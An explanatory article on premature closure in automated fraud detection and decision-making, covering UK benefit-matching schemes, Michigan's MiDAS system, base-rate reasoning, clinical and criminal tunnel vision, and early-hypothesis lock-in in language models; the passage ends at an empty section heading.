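# Premature hypothesis commitment in automated decision-making, and the evidence standards that guard against it

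## How an automated flag becomes an accusation

Premature hypothesis commitment is the error of settling on one explanation too early and acting on it. In automated decision-making, the explanation is usually a hypothesis of wrongdoing, an unproven supposition that a particular person or organisation has broken a law or rule. A computer system marks someone as a likely cheat or criminal. The system or the people who rely on it then stop a payment, demand money, make an arrest or write to the police before the evidence is good enough. The core of the error is premature closure, which means ending an inquiry on one hypothesis without seeking or weighing evidence that is practical to obtain and could change the decision. Courts guard against it with standards of proof, legal rules about how sure a decision-maker must be before taking a given step.

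Agencies often hold more records than their staff can read, so they turn to automated systems. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and it may hear nothing from a family between the claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday. Fraud and error led to about £270 million in overpayments in 2024-25, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Most of the overpayments arose because families had not reported a change, such as a move abroad. Comparing claims with airline records can identify families who have moved, whom a caseworker reading files would rarely find.

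### The kinds of system

Rule-based data matching compares two sets of records and flags cases where they disagree in a predefined way. HMRC's airline comparison, for example, uses passenger records from the Home Office (the interior ministry) to flag claimants who appear to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks.

A statistical risk score is an estimate of how likely a new case is to be fraudulent, made by a model fitted to past cases. Officials choose a threshold, and cases that score above it go to a person for review. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, has scored requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, since about 2022, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

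Biometric matching converts a photograph of a face, or a fingerprint, into a set of numbers and returns a list of candidates ranked by how similar their stored images are to it. Without a minimum similarity score, a search returns the nearest candidate even when the right person is not in the collection.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of automated system that can raise a flag. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can summarise files, answer questions and draft letters. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as email, web forms or databases. It can read a company's accounts, write down a suspicion and send it to a regulator, even if nobody specified in advance what counts as suspicious.

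### One claim in five stages

Ruth, an invented claimant, loses her job in February and claims unemployment benefit. She reports no earnings for March. That month, her former employer pays her for holiday she earned before she left, and reports the payment to the tax authority.

Overnight, a matching program compares the two records and marks her claim. This is a flag, an automated output that marks a person, record or event as suspicious. It establishes that one record shows a payment and the other shows none. Once a check has ruled out the innocent explanations that are easy to check, such as a mistyped number, a namesake or a payment that belongs to an earlier month, the flag becomes a lead, which is information that justifies further inquiry but no action against her. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff did this by searching payroll records for signs that claimants still worked in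 Britain, and they dropped 12% of the matches before anyone received a letter.

The next stage is investigation, in which the agency asks Ruth and her employer what the payment was for. The agency then makes a finding, a conclusion on whether wrongdoing occurred, which may be the basis for a penalty or other measure. To find that Ruth committed fraud, the agency must conclude separately that she received money she was not due and that she concealed the payment on purpose. The mismatch between the records is relevant to the first conclusion but provides almost no evidence about the second. The last stage is adverse action, which is any step that harms her, such as a debt notice, a penalty or a suspended payment.

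Michigan let a machine decide alone at nearly every one of these stages. Around 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When MiDAS detected a discrepancy between employers' and claimants' records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and those on paper had 14. If a claimant didn't answer, MiDAS determined by default that she had committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same determination, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information, because the program had no way to determine intent. MiDAS then issued the notices and demanded repayment with a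 penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS intercepted her tax refunds, and after that the agency garnished her wages. Had Ruth lived in Michigan in 2014 and overlooked one email, MiDAS could have determined in less than two weeks that she had committed fraud over her holiday pay.

An automated system may instead recommend a decision for a person to review. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the Michigan agency, had proposed that MiDAS draft decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager for approval, so disagreeing would have taken more work than agreeing. The agency did leave some determinations to its staff, but they could only apply the same logic trees (fixed chains of yes-or-no rules) as the software, so they added no check on those rules. The trees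 required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to respond.

The mildest use of an automated flag is to rank or select cases for review. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. High-scoring requests go to an employee, mixed with a control group of other requests. The employee isn't shown the score or told that the model made the referral. DWP states that a person makes every payment decision, but according to the same record, referred requests take one day longer at the median than requests "approved automatically". It appears that requests are decided without a person only when they are approved.

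In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of October 2026, the minister responsible said that DWP uses no artificial intelligence "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department has also been trialling a machine-learning model to choose claims for review. Both statements can be true if reviewing a claim's accuracy does not count as a fraud investigation, but a claimant who has to produce bank statements may not notice the difference.

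The stages do not always come in order. HMRC suspended Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, so adverse action came before any finding. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants during the first full rollout of its travel-data check, between August and October 2025. By April 2026 it had found 59% of them eligible and 38% ineligible, and the remaining cases were still open. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff had made each decision to suspend. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension.

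Some laws try to keep a flag separate from an accusation. The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires federal agencies to verify a match independently, notify the person and allow time for a challenge before they cut a benefit (Ortiz, 2022, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*). The House committee that handled a 1990 amendment wrote that nobody should lose a benefit over a "raw hit", but the amendment lets an agency's data board waive independent verification where it has high confidence in certain data. Britain has made a similar promise about a scheme that began in October 2026, in which banks flag accounts that may break the savings or residence rules for benefits. According to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", and no decision on entitlement can rest on the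 bank's information alone. While Parliament was debating the scheme, the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE (2025) objected that the Bill did not contain this safeguard. The charity CPAG adds that after a flag DWP will follow its ordinary processes, which include suspending payment.

### How much a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged person did anything wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the share of wrongdoers in the population being screened. Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and that 1% of the claims are fraudulent. A system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the honest ones.

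| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 flags, 900 are correct, or about 15%. The other 4,950 are false positives, raised against honest claimants. They outnumber the correct flags because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false positives. The system flags 90% of fraudulent claims, but people can easily misread that figure as the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent.

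Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same result more quickly when one writes it in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the flag, this is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds of fraud before the flag are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 18 gives 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is a probability of 2/13, again about 15%. So the flag makes fraud about fifteen times more probable than before, but still improbable.

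The share of the same system's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10% of claims are fraudulent, two flags in three are correct. If only 0.1% are fraudulent, fewer than 2% of flags are correct. At a base rate of 1%, a flag makes fraud more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 99. A system that catches 90% of frauds meets that threshold only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.9% of honest claims.

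Investigation supplies further evidence, which can have a likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose Ruth's employer produces a payslip that lists the March payment as holiday pay, and that such payslips turn up in 2% of fraudulent flagged claims and 20% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, which lowers the odds that she committed fraud from 2:11 to 1:55, a probability below 2%, so a phone call to the employer would have done more than the flag to settle her case.

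Real programmes seldom publish all the figures needed for this calculation, but HMRC's pilot provides nearly all of them. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, opened 3,656 enquiries after its early checks, and judged 61% of the claimants it enquired about ineligible. That is about 2,230 people, or 1.1% of the sample, a base rate similar to the one in the invented example. The National Audit Office put the ineligible share at 54% after counting the matches that the payroll check had removed. A match therefore raised the odds of ineligibility from roughly 1:90 to better than even, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 100, or somewhat less if the matching missed many absent families. The travel data were much stronger evidence than the flag in the example, but nearly half of the matches were still wrong.

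These percentages depend on how HMRC decided who was ineligible. It ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter, so some of the 61% may have been eligible parents. HMRC attributes the lower ineligible share in the first rollout, 38%, to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If so, the share of "correct" flags depends partly on how hard HMRC makes it for people to confirm their eligibility.

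Other published figures are harder to use. DWP reports that its advances model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. If this refers to the share of referrals that turn out to be bad, it could mean 3% against 1% or 60% against 20%, and the transparency record doesn't give either rate. National fraud rates are a poor substitute for a base rate because they tend to measure money. For example, HMRC's 2.0% for Child Benefit is a share of spending, and it includes honest error as well as fraud.

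### One official's mistake and a system's

When one official misreads a payslip, another may still read the next one correctly, but a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time its conditions recur. The passenger data behind HMRC's check covered only flights, so any parent who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border appeared never to have returned. People who cancelled a trip at the last moment could also appear to have gone, because the airlines' records show who intended to travel. In the pilot, a payroll check had caught some of these cases. HMRC dropped it as an upfront step after a staff workshop in May 2025, mainly because the temporary staff available for the rollout lacked the experience to carry it out. When HMRC brought back a simpler version that autumn, it reinstated 5,327 payments automatically.

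Officials who decide cases individually also make many mistakes. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that DWP has rescinded almost 200 fraud penalties it issued between 2023 and 2025, and that it blamed procedural errors and "insufficient evidence". In Michigan, the agency established nearly 27,000 fraud cases by the year after MiDAS began, according to the Detroit weekly Metro Times. Not all of those cases were wrong, but the paper estimates that thousands of people were falsely accused.

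Speed makes repetition worse because accusations can pile up before the first complaints reach anyone who can stop them. HMRC opened 219 enquiries in the first week of its rollout. It recognised around mid-October that something had gone wrong, but opened 5,240 more in the week beginning 20 October, the highest weekly total. In Michigan, claimant Kristen Mendyk's file moved from pending adjudication to closed within several seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Each change was marked "batch", the system's label for an automatic step, yet an agency witness attributed the decision to a human examiner. Mendyk accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly but maintained that it was a mistake, and the program could not examine whether it was.

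The accused often cannot see the reasons either. Michigan's notices explained why the agency believed it had overpaid, but not why it had concluded that the claimant acted on purpose. The earlier questionnaire contained no facts about the allegation and no warning that failing to respond would count as fraud. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. According to a federal appeals opinion on FindLaw, the US Department of Labor and the state's Auditor General criticised the system for several reasons, including its vague fraud notices.

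Secrecy about a statistical score can be deliberate. DWP withholds the architecture of its advances model, its training data and the number of requests it scores, and it has said that some selection criteria in the newer trial must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. The concern is reasonable because a fraudster who knew the criteria could avoid them. DWP also has a good reason to hide the score from its own staff, who might otherwise defer to it. But together these precautions mean that when a claimant asks an official why her request went to review, the official may not know.

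## What premature closure is, and what it is not

An inquiry closes prematurely only if it leaves out evidence that was reasonably easy to get and could have changed the decision. An official who sends Ruth, the invented claimant, a fraud notice without phoning her former employer closes too early, because the call takes a few minutes and might produce a payslip that clears her. If the employer had gone out of business and destroyed its records, skipping the call would not be premature closure, because the call could produce nothing. Nor would it be premature closure if the official had already cleared Ruth on other grounds and the call could no longer change the decision. An official who gets the payslip but leaves it unread in the file has also closed too early.

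Medical definitions are often stricter. *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020) defines premature closure as ending the diagnostic process "before all relevant information is obtained". Taken literally, this would make almost every diagnosis premature, since a doctor can nearly always order another scan. People can meet the standard if it counts only evidence that is practical to obtain and could change the decision.

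### Forming a hypothesis, ceasing to test it and acting on it

Forming a hypothesis early is usually harmless and often necessary. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, a study of a checking aid for doctors, describes diagnosis as two linked processes. A doctor first recognises a pattern and thinks of possible diseases, mostly quickly and without analysis, then checks them more slowly against the findings. The doctor uses the early guess to decide which findings to look for. Similarly, nobody would phone Ruth's employer without first suspecting that the payment might be undeclared wages.

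The criminologist D. Kim Rossmo gave police more restrictive advice, which was to develop no hypothesis until they had investigated exhaustively and had recorded and considered all the facts (Rossmo, 2006, *Criminal Investigation Failures*). This is hard to follow in a large case. Rossmo's own *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation* (2021) explains that police may collect thousands of suspects after a serious crime and must rank them before they can check alibis. A ranking is already a set of hypotheses about who is more likely to be guilty. Detectives can still keep testing the names at the top of the list and remain willing to move them down.

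Closure happens when the testing stops, whether or not anyone acts. An official might mark Ruth's file "probable fraud" and send her nothing, and the harm would come months later, when a colleague relied on the note. An agency can also act without closing. When HMRC suspended Child Benefit at the start of an enquiry, it then asked parents for evidence, so the enquiry was still open. The suspension may still have been wrong, because a match with airline records may be too little evidence for stopping a family's money.

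### Wason's number task

An experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how people stop testing a hypothesis they could easily have refuted. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these followed a simple rule. Each student tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. After every set, Wason told the student whether it followed the rule. He told them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

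One 19-year-old student first tried 8, 10, 12, because each number was two more than the last. She then tried 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four sets conformed, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. Her tests could not have revealed the mistake, because any set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, which was Wason's actual rule. He would have answered yes under either rule, so each yes had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no reason to prefer one rule over the other. The set 1, 2, 3 would have separated them, because it is in increasing order but does not go up by two. A descending set such as 6, 4, 2 would not have helped, since it breaks both rules.

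Only six students were right on their first announcement of the rule, while 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. The six tried an average of eight sets before announcing, compared with 3.7 for the 22. For every set that agreed with the reasons they had written down, the six tried about 1.8 that conflicted with them, compared with 0.24 for the 22. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first set reappeared as all or part of the rule they announced.

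Ten students corrected themselves at their next attempt after Wason told them they were wrong. Others found it harder to give up their rule, and three announced it again in different words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on bad pronunciation.

The task may exaggerate how readily people stop. Wason asked the students to use as few sets as possible, and he acknowledged that those used to number puzzles might have assumed only one rule could fit. The students also faced no penalty for a wrong announcement, and the experimenter corrected it at once. When an agency tests its hypothesis by sending a debt notice, the recipient bears the burden of the test, and the agency may never learn that it was wrong.

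### Errors of diagnosis

Medicine has studied premature closure more than any other field. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven were nobody's fault, and the researchers identified 548 contributing factors in the other 93. Organisational faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in thinking contributed to 74%. The most common cause was premature closure, which they defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

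That last result may be partly an artefact. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* found that students made errors because of faulty knowledge or skills far more often than Graber's experts did. It suggests that Graber's team had too little detail about the doctors' reasoning to detect gaps in knowledge, and so attributed some of them to premature closure. A doctor who has never heard of a disease cannot consider it, and without that detail, this looks the same as ending the search too soon.

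In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe closure as it happened. They asked 58 fourth-year students to diagnose 12 written cases each, four with a conspicuous but misleading detail at the beginning, four with one at the end and four without one. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the patient's history could suggest that an earlier prostate cancer had come back. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.11 when it came first and 0.17 when it came last. Students spent about 11% less time per word when the detail came first, but not significantly less when it came last. This is what one would expect if an early hypothesis made them less interested in the rest of the case.

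The experiment doesn't establish that closure caused most of the mistakes. When the misleading detail came last, students gave the wrong diagnoses it suggested almost as often as when it came earlier (30% of the time, against 33%), although they had read the rest of the case at normal speed. Students were also told to work quickly and that first impressions were often correct, which could have enlarged the effect. Staal, Alsma and colleagues point out in their study of 117 junior doctors that slow reasoning is not necessarily more accurate, so speed is an imperfect sign of closure.

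Experience does not reliably prevent premature closure. Ely, Graber and Croskerry warn that doctors do much of their work through fast, well-practised routines and may become overconfident when a situation seems familiar. An official who reads benefit mismatches all day is in a similar position.

### Tunnel vision in criminal cases

Lawyers usually call the corresponding error tunnel vision. Findley and Scott (2006), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, saw it in almost every one of the more than 170 American convictions that DNA evidence had overturned in the previous 15 years. They traced it to ordinary habits of thought, the pressures of an adversarial system, and rules and training that encourage it. According to Innocence Canada's *Tunnel Vision*, a Canadian inquiry defined the term as an overly narrow focus on one theory that unreasonably colours how people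 evaluate information and act on it. This definition is broader than premature closure because it includes biased inquiries that are still going on.

Rossmo and Pollock analysed 50 failed investigations of murder and sexual assault, most of which had led to wrongful convictions. They identified 363 causes and classed 61% of them as personal, meaning within the detective's control. Rossmo describes a common turning point at which detectives move from an evidence-based to a suspect-based investigation. They stop trying to establish what happened and, believing they know who did it, gather material for the prosecution.

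The police in Saskatoon, Canada, settled on a suspect prematurely after Gail Miller, a nursing assistant, was murdered in January 1969. They first suspected a serial rapist who had been attacking women in the neighbourhood, but they could not take that lead any further. Items from Miller's purse then led them towards a house that David Milgaard, aged 16, had visited with friends on the morning of the murder. The friends denied knowing anything. After repeated questioning and a night in jail, one of them, Nichol John, told detectives that she had seen Milgaard stab Miller. Her accounts had varied greatly, and the place she described was not on Miller's usual three-minute walk to the bus stop. A court convicted Milgaard, and he spent 23 years in prison. In 1997, DNA from Miller's uniform matched Larry Fisher, the serial rapist, who had been living in the basement of the same house.

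Rossmo's 50 investigations and Graber's 100 diagnoses were all known failures. Without a comparable set of successes, they cannot show how often an early commitment ends in error, only that it is common among known errors.

### How acting early produces its own support

Fisher's wife had told the police that her husband might be the killer, but they dismissed her warning because a court had already convicted Milgaard. The strongest evidence for that conviction was a statement that the detectives themselves had obtained under pressure. An accusation changes how suspects and witnesses behave, and investigators who are already convinced can easily mistake the change for confirmation.

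Almost any behaviour can be read as a sign of guilt. At the trial of Guy Paul Morin, a Canadian wrongly convicted of murdering the girl who lived next door, the prosecution argued that his absence from her funeral showed a guilty conscience. Yet the police had been watching the funeral in case the killer came, so attending might also have looked suspicious. If innocent neighbours stay away about as often as guilty ones, absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of guilt.

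Confessions also depend on what investigators did to get them, although they seem much stronger. Detectives in California questioned 14-year-old Michael Crowe for hours about his sister's murder, promised him leniency and lied about the evidence. He said he knew he had done it only because "they told me I did". His sister's blood later turned up on another man's clothing. In the Dutch Schiedam Park murder case, investigators kept questioning a suspect for four months after he retracted his confession, and the confession still counted against him (In-Mind, *From Pervasive Beliefs To Wrongful Convictions*).

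Fear, silence and repayment raise the same problem in a benefits case. Ruth may sound frightened on the phone because she cannot afford to lose the money. If 60% of flagged claimants who committed fraud ignore the agency's letter, and so do 50% of those who didn't, her silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. It raises the probability that she committed fraud from 15% to about 17.5%, yet Michigan treated such silence as proof of intentional fraud.

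Repayment becomes weaker evidence of fraud as the threatened penalty grows. Suppose an agency's polite letter leads 20% of fraudulent claimants and 2% of honest ones to repay, a likelihood ratio of 10. The agency then threatens a penalty of four times the debt, and the shares rise to 80% and 40%. It receives many more repayments, but the likelihood ratio falls to 2 because so many honest people are paying to end the matter. If the agency counts every repayment as a confirmed fraud, its flags will look more accurate as it increases the penalty.

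### Errors that resemble premature closure

In anchoring, the first piece of information keeps too much influence over later judgements. An official who starts from the mismatch might read Ruth's payslip and stay almost as suspicious. Confirmation bias affects which evidence people look for and how they read it. The official might request six months of bank statements to look for other hidden income, but never ask what the March payment was for. In both examples the inquiry continues. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, found that anchoring was associated with both premature closure and delay in reaching the correct diagnosis, so a bad start can make an inquiry too short or too long.

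Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An official who would have phoned the employer after a neighbour's tip, but not after a computer match, shows automation bias, which here leads directly to premature closure. Overconfidence is being surer than the evidence warrants. It doesn't always lead to premature closure, since an official may put the chance of fraud at 95% when the evidence supports 15% and still phone the employer. Premature closure can also occur without overconfidence, as when an official thinks fraud is as likely as not but closes the file without phoning because forty more are waiting.

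Fabrication is also different from premature closure, which leaves a gap in the file that a reviewer can notice. If the official writes that the employer confirmed undeclared wages when nobody phoned, the invented evidence hides that gap.

Many writers class premature closure as a bias. Al Essa and colleagues instead regard it as a result of a doctor's confidence in an early, biased hypothesis. Their view fits individual doctors, but an organisation can close an inquiry without anyone feeling confident. MiDAS, the Michigan program, closed a case when a deadline passed, and HMRC dropped a useful check because it lacked experienced staff. It is therefore better to define closure by what happened to the evidence than by anyone's state of mind.

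### Hard cases

If the official accuses Ruth of fraud without phoning the employer, that is premature closure even if the accusation turns out to be right. An agency that sent a fraud notice after every flag would be right about some claimants and wrong about others, even though it treated them all the same way. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with simulated patients, participants who received a diagnosis in advance asked fewer questions about the patient's history, whether or not the diagnosis was correct, and rarely probed the diagnosis itself. Rossmo is more lenient. He notes that an accurate rush to judgment need not cause a failure by itself, though it may make a detective less willing to change his mind. That is true of a single case, but an agency that repeats the procedure thousands of times cannot count on being right every time.

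A careful inquiry can also end in error. For example, a fault in the employer's software might label Ruth's holiday pay as March wages. The employer confirms the entry by telephone, the bank statement matches it, and Ruth cannot remember what the money was for. The agency concludes that she earned wages in March, and a year later an audit uncovers the fault. The finding was wrong, but the agency had not closed the inquiry prematurely if no practical check would have exposed the mistake.

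The Milgaard case shows why the date matters. Whether the detectives closed too early depends on the evidence they could have obtained in 1969, not on what the DNA test showed in 1997. They could have compared John's story with Miller's route to the bus, and the laboratory could have tested the semen recovered at the autopsy but never did.

In an emergency, waiting for evidence may do more harm than acting without it. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on urgent care outside hospitals, describes a doctor who is unsure whether to give a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with mild stroke symptoms. The drug may cause bleeding, but withholding it may also harm the patient. Omission bias is the tendency to give more weight to harm from acting than to the same harm from doing nothing. If a further test would take longer than the patient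 can safely wait, treating without it is not premature closure, and the doctor can keep investigating after treatment begins. Similarly, a bank employee who notices that someone is emptying a pensioner's account can hold the transfer for an hour and phone her.

An investigator who never closes an inquiry makes the opposite mistake. An official might keep Ruth's benefit suspended while asking for a fourth year of bank statements that could not change the decision. If she is innocent, she goes without money for no reason. If the agency instead keeps paying her during the inquiry and she is guilty, the delay prolongs the fraud. An inquiry should end once the remaining evidence could not change the decision or is not worth gathering. Whether it is worth gathering depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

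### Is "premature" only hindsight?

Critics object that people call a closure premature only after they learn that the conclusion was wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight case histories and asked which biases they could find. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis looked correct and 3.45 when it looked wrong, and they barely agreed on which biases were present. Dhaliwal (2016), in *Premature closure? Not so fast*, had found the names of these errors useful as a shared vocabulary for analysing past mistakes, but concluded from the study that they might not serve even that purpose.

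The objection seriously weakens the counts by Graber and Rossmo, who began with cases they knew had gone wrong. It is much weaker against a definition based on obtainable evidence. The file records whether anyone phoned Ruth's employer, and a reviewer can check it without knowing whether a court cleared or convicted her. Experiments avoid the problem too, because the researchers decide what to measure before anyone makes a mistake, as Al Essa's team did with reading time.

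Rossmo suggests rearranging the order in which the evidence appears, another test that does not depend on the outcome. Multiplying the same likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same result, so if the conclusion changes, the reasoning is probably flawed.

Hindsight can still influence a reviewer's view of which checks were worth making, because the check that would have exposed the error looks obvious afterwards. An agency can limit this effect by having officials write down, before they decide, which checks they are leaving out and why.

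## Why language models settle on a hypothesis too early

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is given the text so far, picks one and adds it. The text soon includes the model's own sentences, so an early guess influences everything it writes afterwards.

In symbols, if x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

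P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose an agency asks a model to assess the claim of Ruth, the invented claimant with the holiday pay. If the model begins "The claimant appears to have concealed earnings in March", the most natural continuation is about dates, amounts and motives. If it begins "The two records disagree about a payment in March", a list of possible explanations is more natural. The file is the same in both cases, and chance may decide which opening the model writes, since most systems pick tokens partly at random. Lock-in is this tendency of later reasoning steps to follow an early hypothesis. An agency can also supply the hypothesis, for example by writing "suspected fraud" at the top of the file.

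Lock-in is a matter of degree. Staying consistent with earlier lines lets a model finish a long calculation, but the model can also write "however" and change course. Only experiments can show how often it does so when it should.

### A formal model of lock-in

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe lock-in as a process with three stages:

1. The model draws an initial hypothesis h₀ from the possibilities that the question q suggests to it, written h₀ ~ P(h | q).
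2. It writes a chain of reasoning, drawing each token Rₜ from P(Rₜ | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁), so every token depends on the initial hypothesis.
3. It states an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, which depend on the question and the whole chain.

If tokens supporting the initial hypothesis h₀ become more likely as supporting text accumulates, and the model's stated confidence rises with the share of such tokens, then confidence grows as the chain of reasoning gets longer. Accuracy does not grow, because the answer is right only if h₀ is right, and h₀ was fixed in stage 1. If h₀ is wrong 40% of the time, accuracy stays at 60% however long the model reasons, while its average confidence might climb from 70% to 95%.

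Hiremath and Hiremath call this an idealisation. Real language models don't draw a hypothesis in a separate step, although the first few tokens of their reasoning can have the same effect. Models can also abandon a hypothesis halfway through, which the derivation does not allow. The three stages therefore describe what would happen if lock-in were complete.

Their own experiment suggests that it isn't. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One question was whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. They used four versions of the prompt, ranging from a request for an immediate answer to a request for an extensive solution that tried several approaches. They then asked the model how confident it was. In the table below, mean confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

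| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 |
| Extensive | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 |

Accuracy rose by 28 points between no reasoning and extensive reasoning, and the gap between confidence and accuracy halved. Under complete lock-in, accuracy would have stayed level and the gap would have widened. Confidence could hardly rise because it was already near its maximum before the model reasoned. Some details do fit the theory. The model answered the question about A, B and C wrongly with a confidence of 1.0 both without reasoning and after brief reasoning. Accuracy also fell between the brief and the step-by-step versions while confidence rose slightly.

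The paper's main claim is about a different measure, expected calibration error, which is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. It can never be smaller than the overall gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel out only in the gap. But the paper reports a calibration error of 0.04 and a gap of 0.49 with no reasoning. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different data, so the reported rise and fall in calibration error is weak evidence. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence. If the model was more likely to omit its confidence when it was unsure, the usable responses would exaggerate its confidence.

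### A wrong answer that survives reasoning

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo ran the question 210 times under five sets of background instructions. In half the runs the model used its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the visible answer. It recommended walking in 194 runs and driving in 10, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6, so 95% of its clear recommendations were wrong. Telling it that the car was parked in the driveway made no clear difference.

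One set of instructions required a fixed template with a slot for the recommended action, and all 42 runs under it gave the wrong answer, "walk". Jo suggests that the template forces the model to choose early. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because 17 of 20 randomly sampled runs in each mode were already wrong with no background instructions, which left little room for the template to make things worse. When Jo combined the template with the information about the driveway, the model in thinking mode was again wrong in 17 of 20 sampled runs.

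Extended thinking reduced wrong answers by only about 5 percentage points, though 9 of the 10 correct answers came from runs that used it. It had seemed more useful in an earlier version of the experiment, where wrong answers fell to 45% under one set of instructions. Jo then read the transcripts and found that the model had often run out of its 1,024 tokens before answering. After Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, most of the apparent benefit disappeared. In one of the longer transcripts, the model compares walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly raises the possibility that the car might already be near the car wash, but never establishes where the car is. An official who writes "possibly holiday pay?" in the margin of Ruth's file and then sends the fraud notice makes a similar mistake.

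It is harder to establish whether the model had settled on "walk" before it began to reason. Jo tried to score whether each answer came before its reasoning, but dropped the scoring because it failed a validation check. Jo then used a second model trained to answer questions about hidden states, the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, which suggests that "walk" was the default and that reasoning occasionally overturned it. The method is fragile, since rewording the question to the second model changed its score on a control test from 2 out of 16 to 11 out of 16. Jo also cites stronger work by Cox and colleagues, who could usually predict a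 model's final answer from its hidden states before any reasoning began. They changed the answer in more than half of cases by altering those states.

Jo tested one model on one question, so the 95% does not estimate how often language models commit to wrong answers. The model may associate short distances with walking, which would explain the result without any general tendency to settle on a hypothesis too early.

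### Why agreement between runs does not verify an accusation

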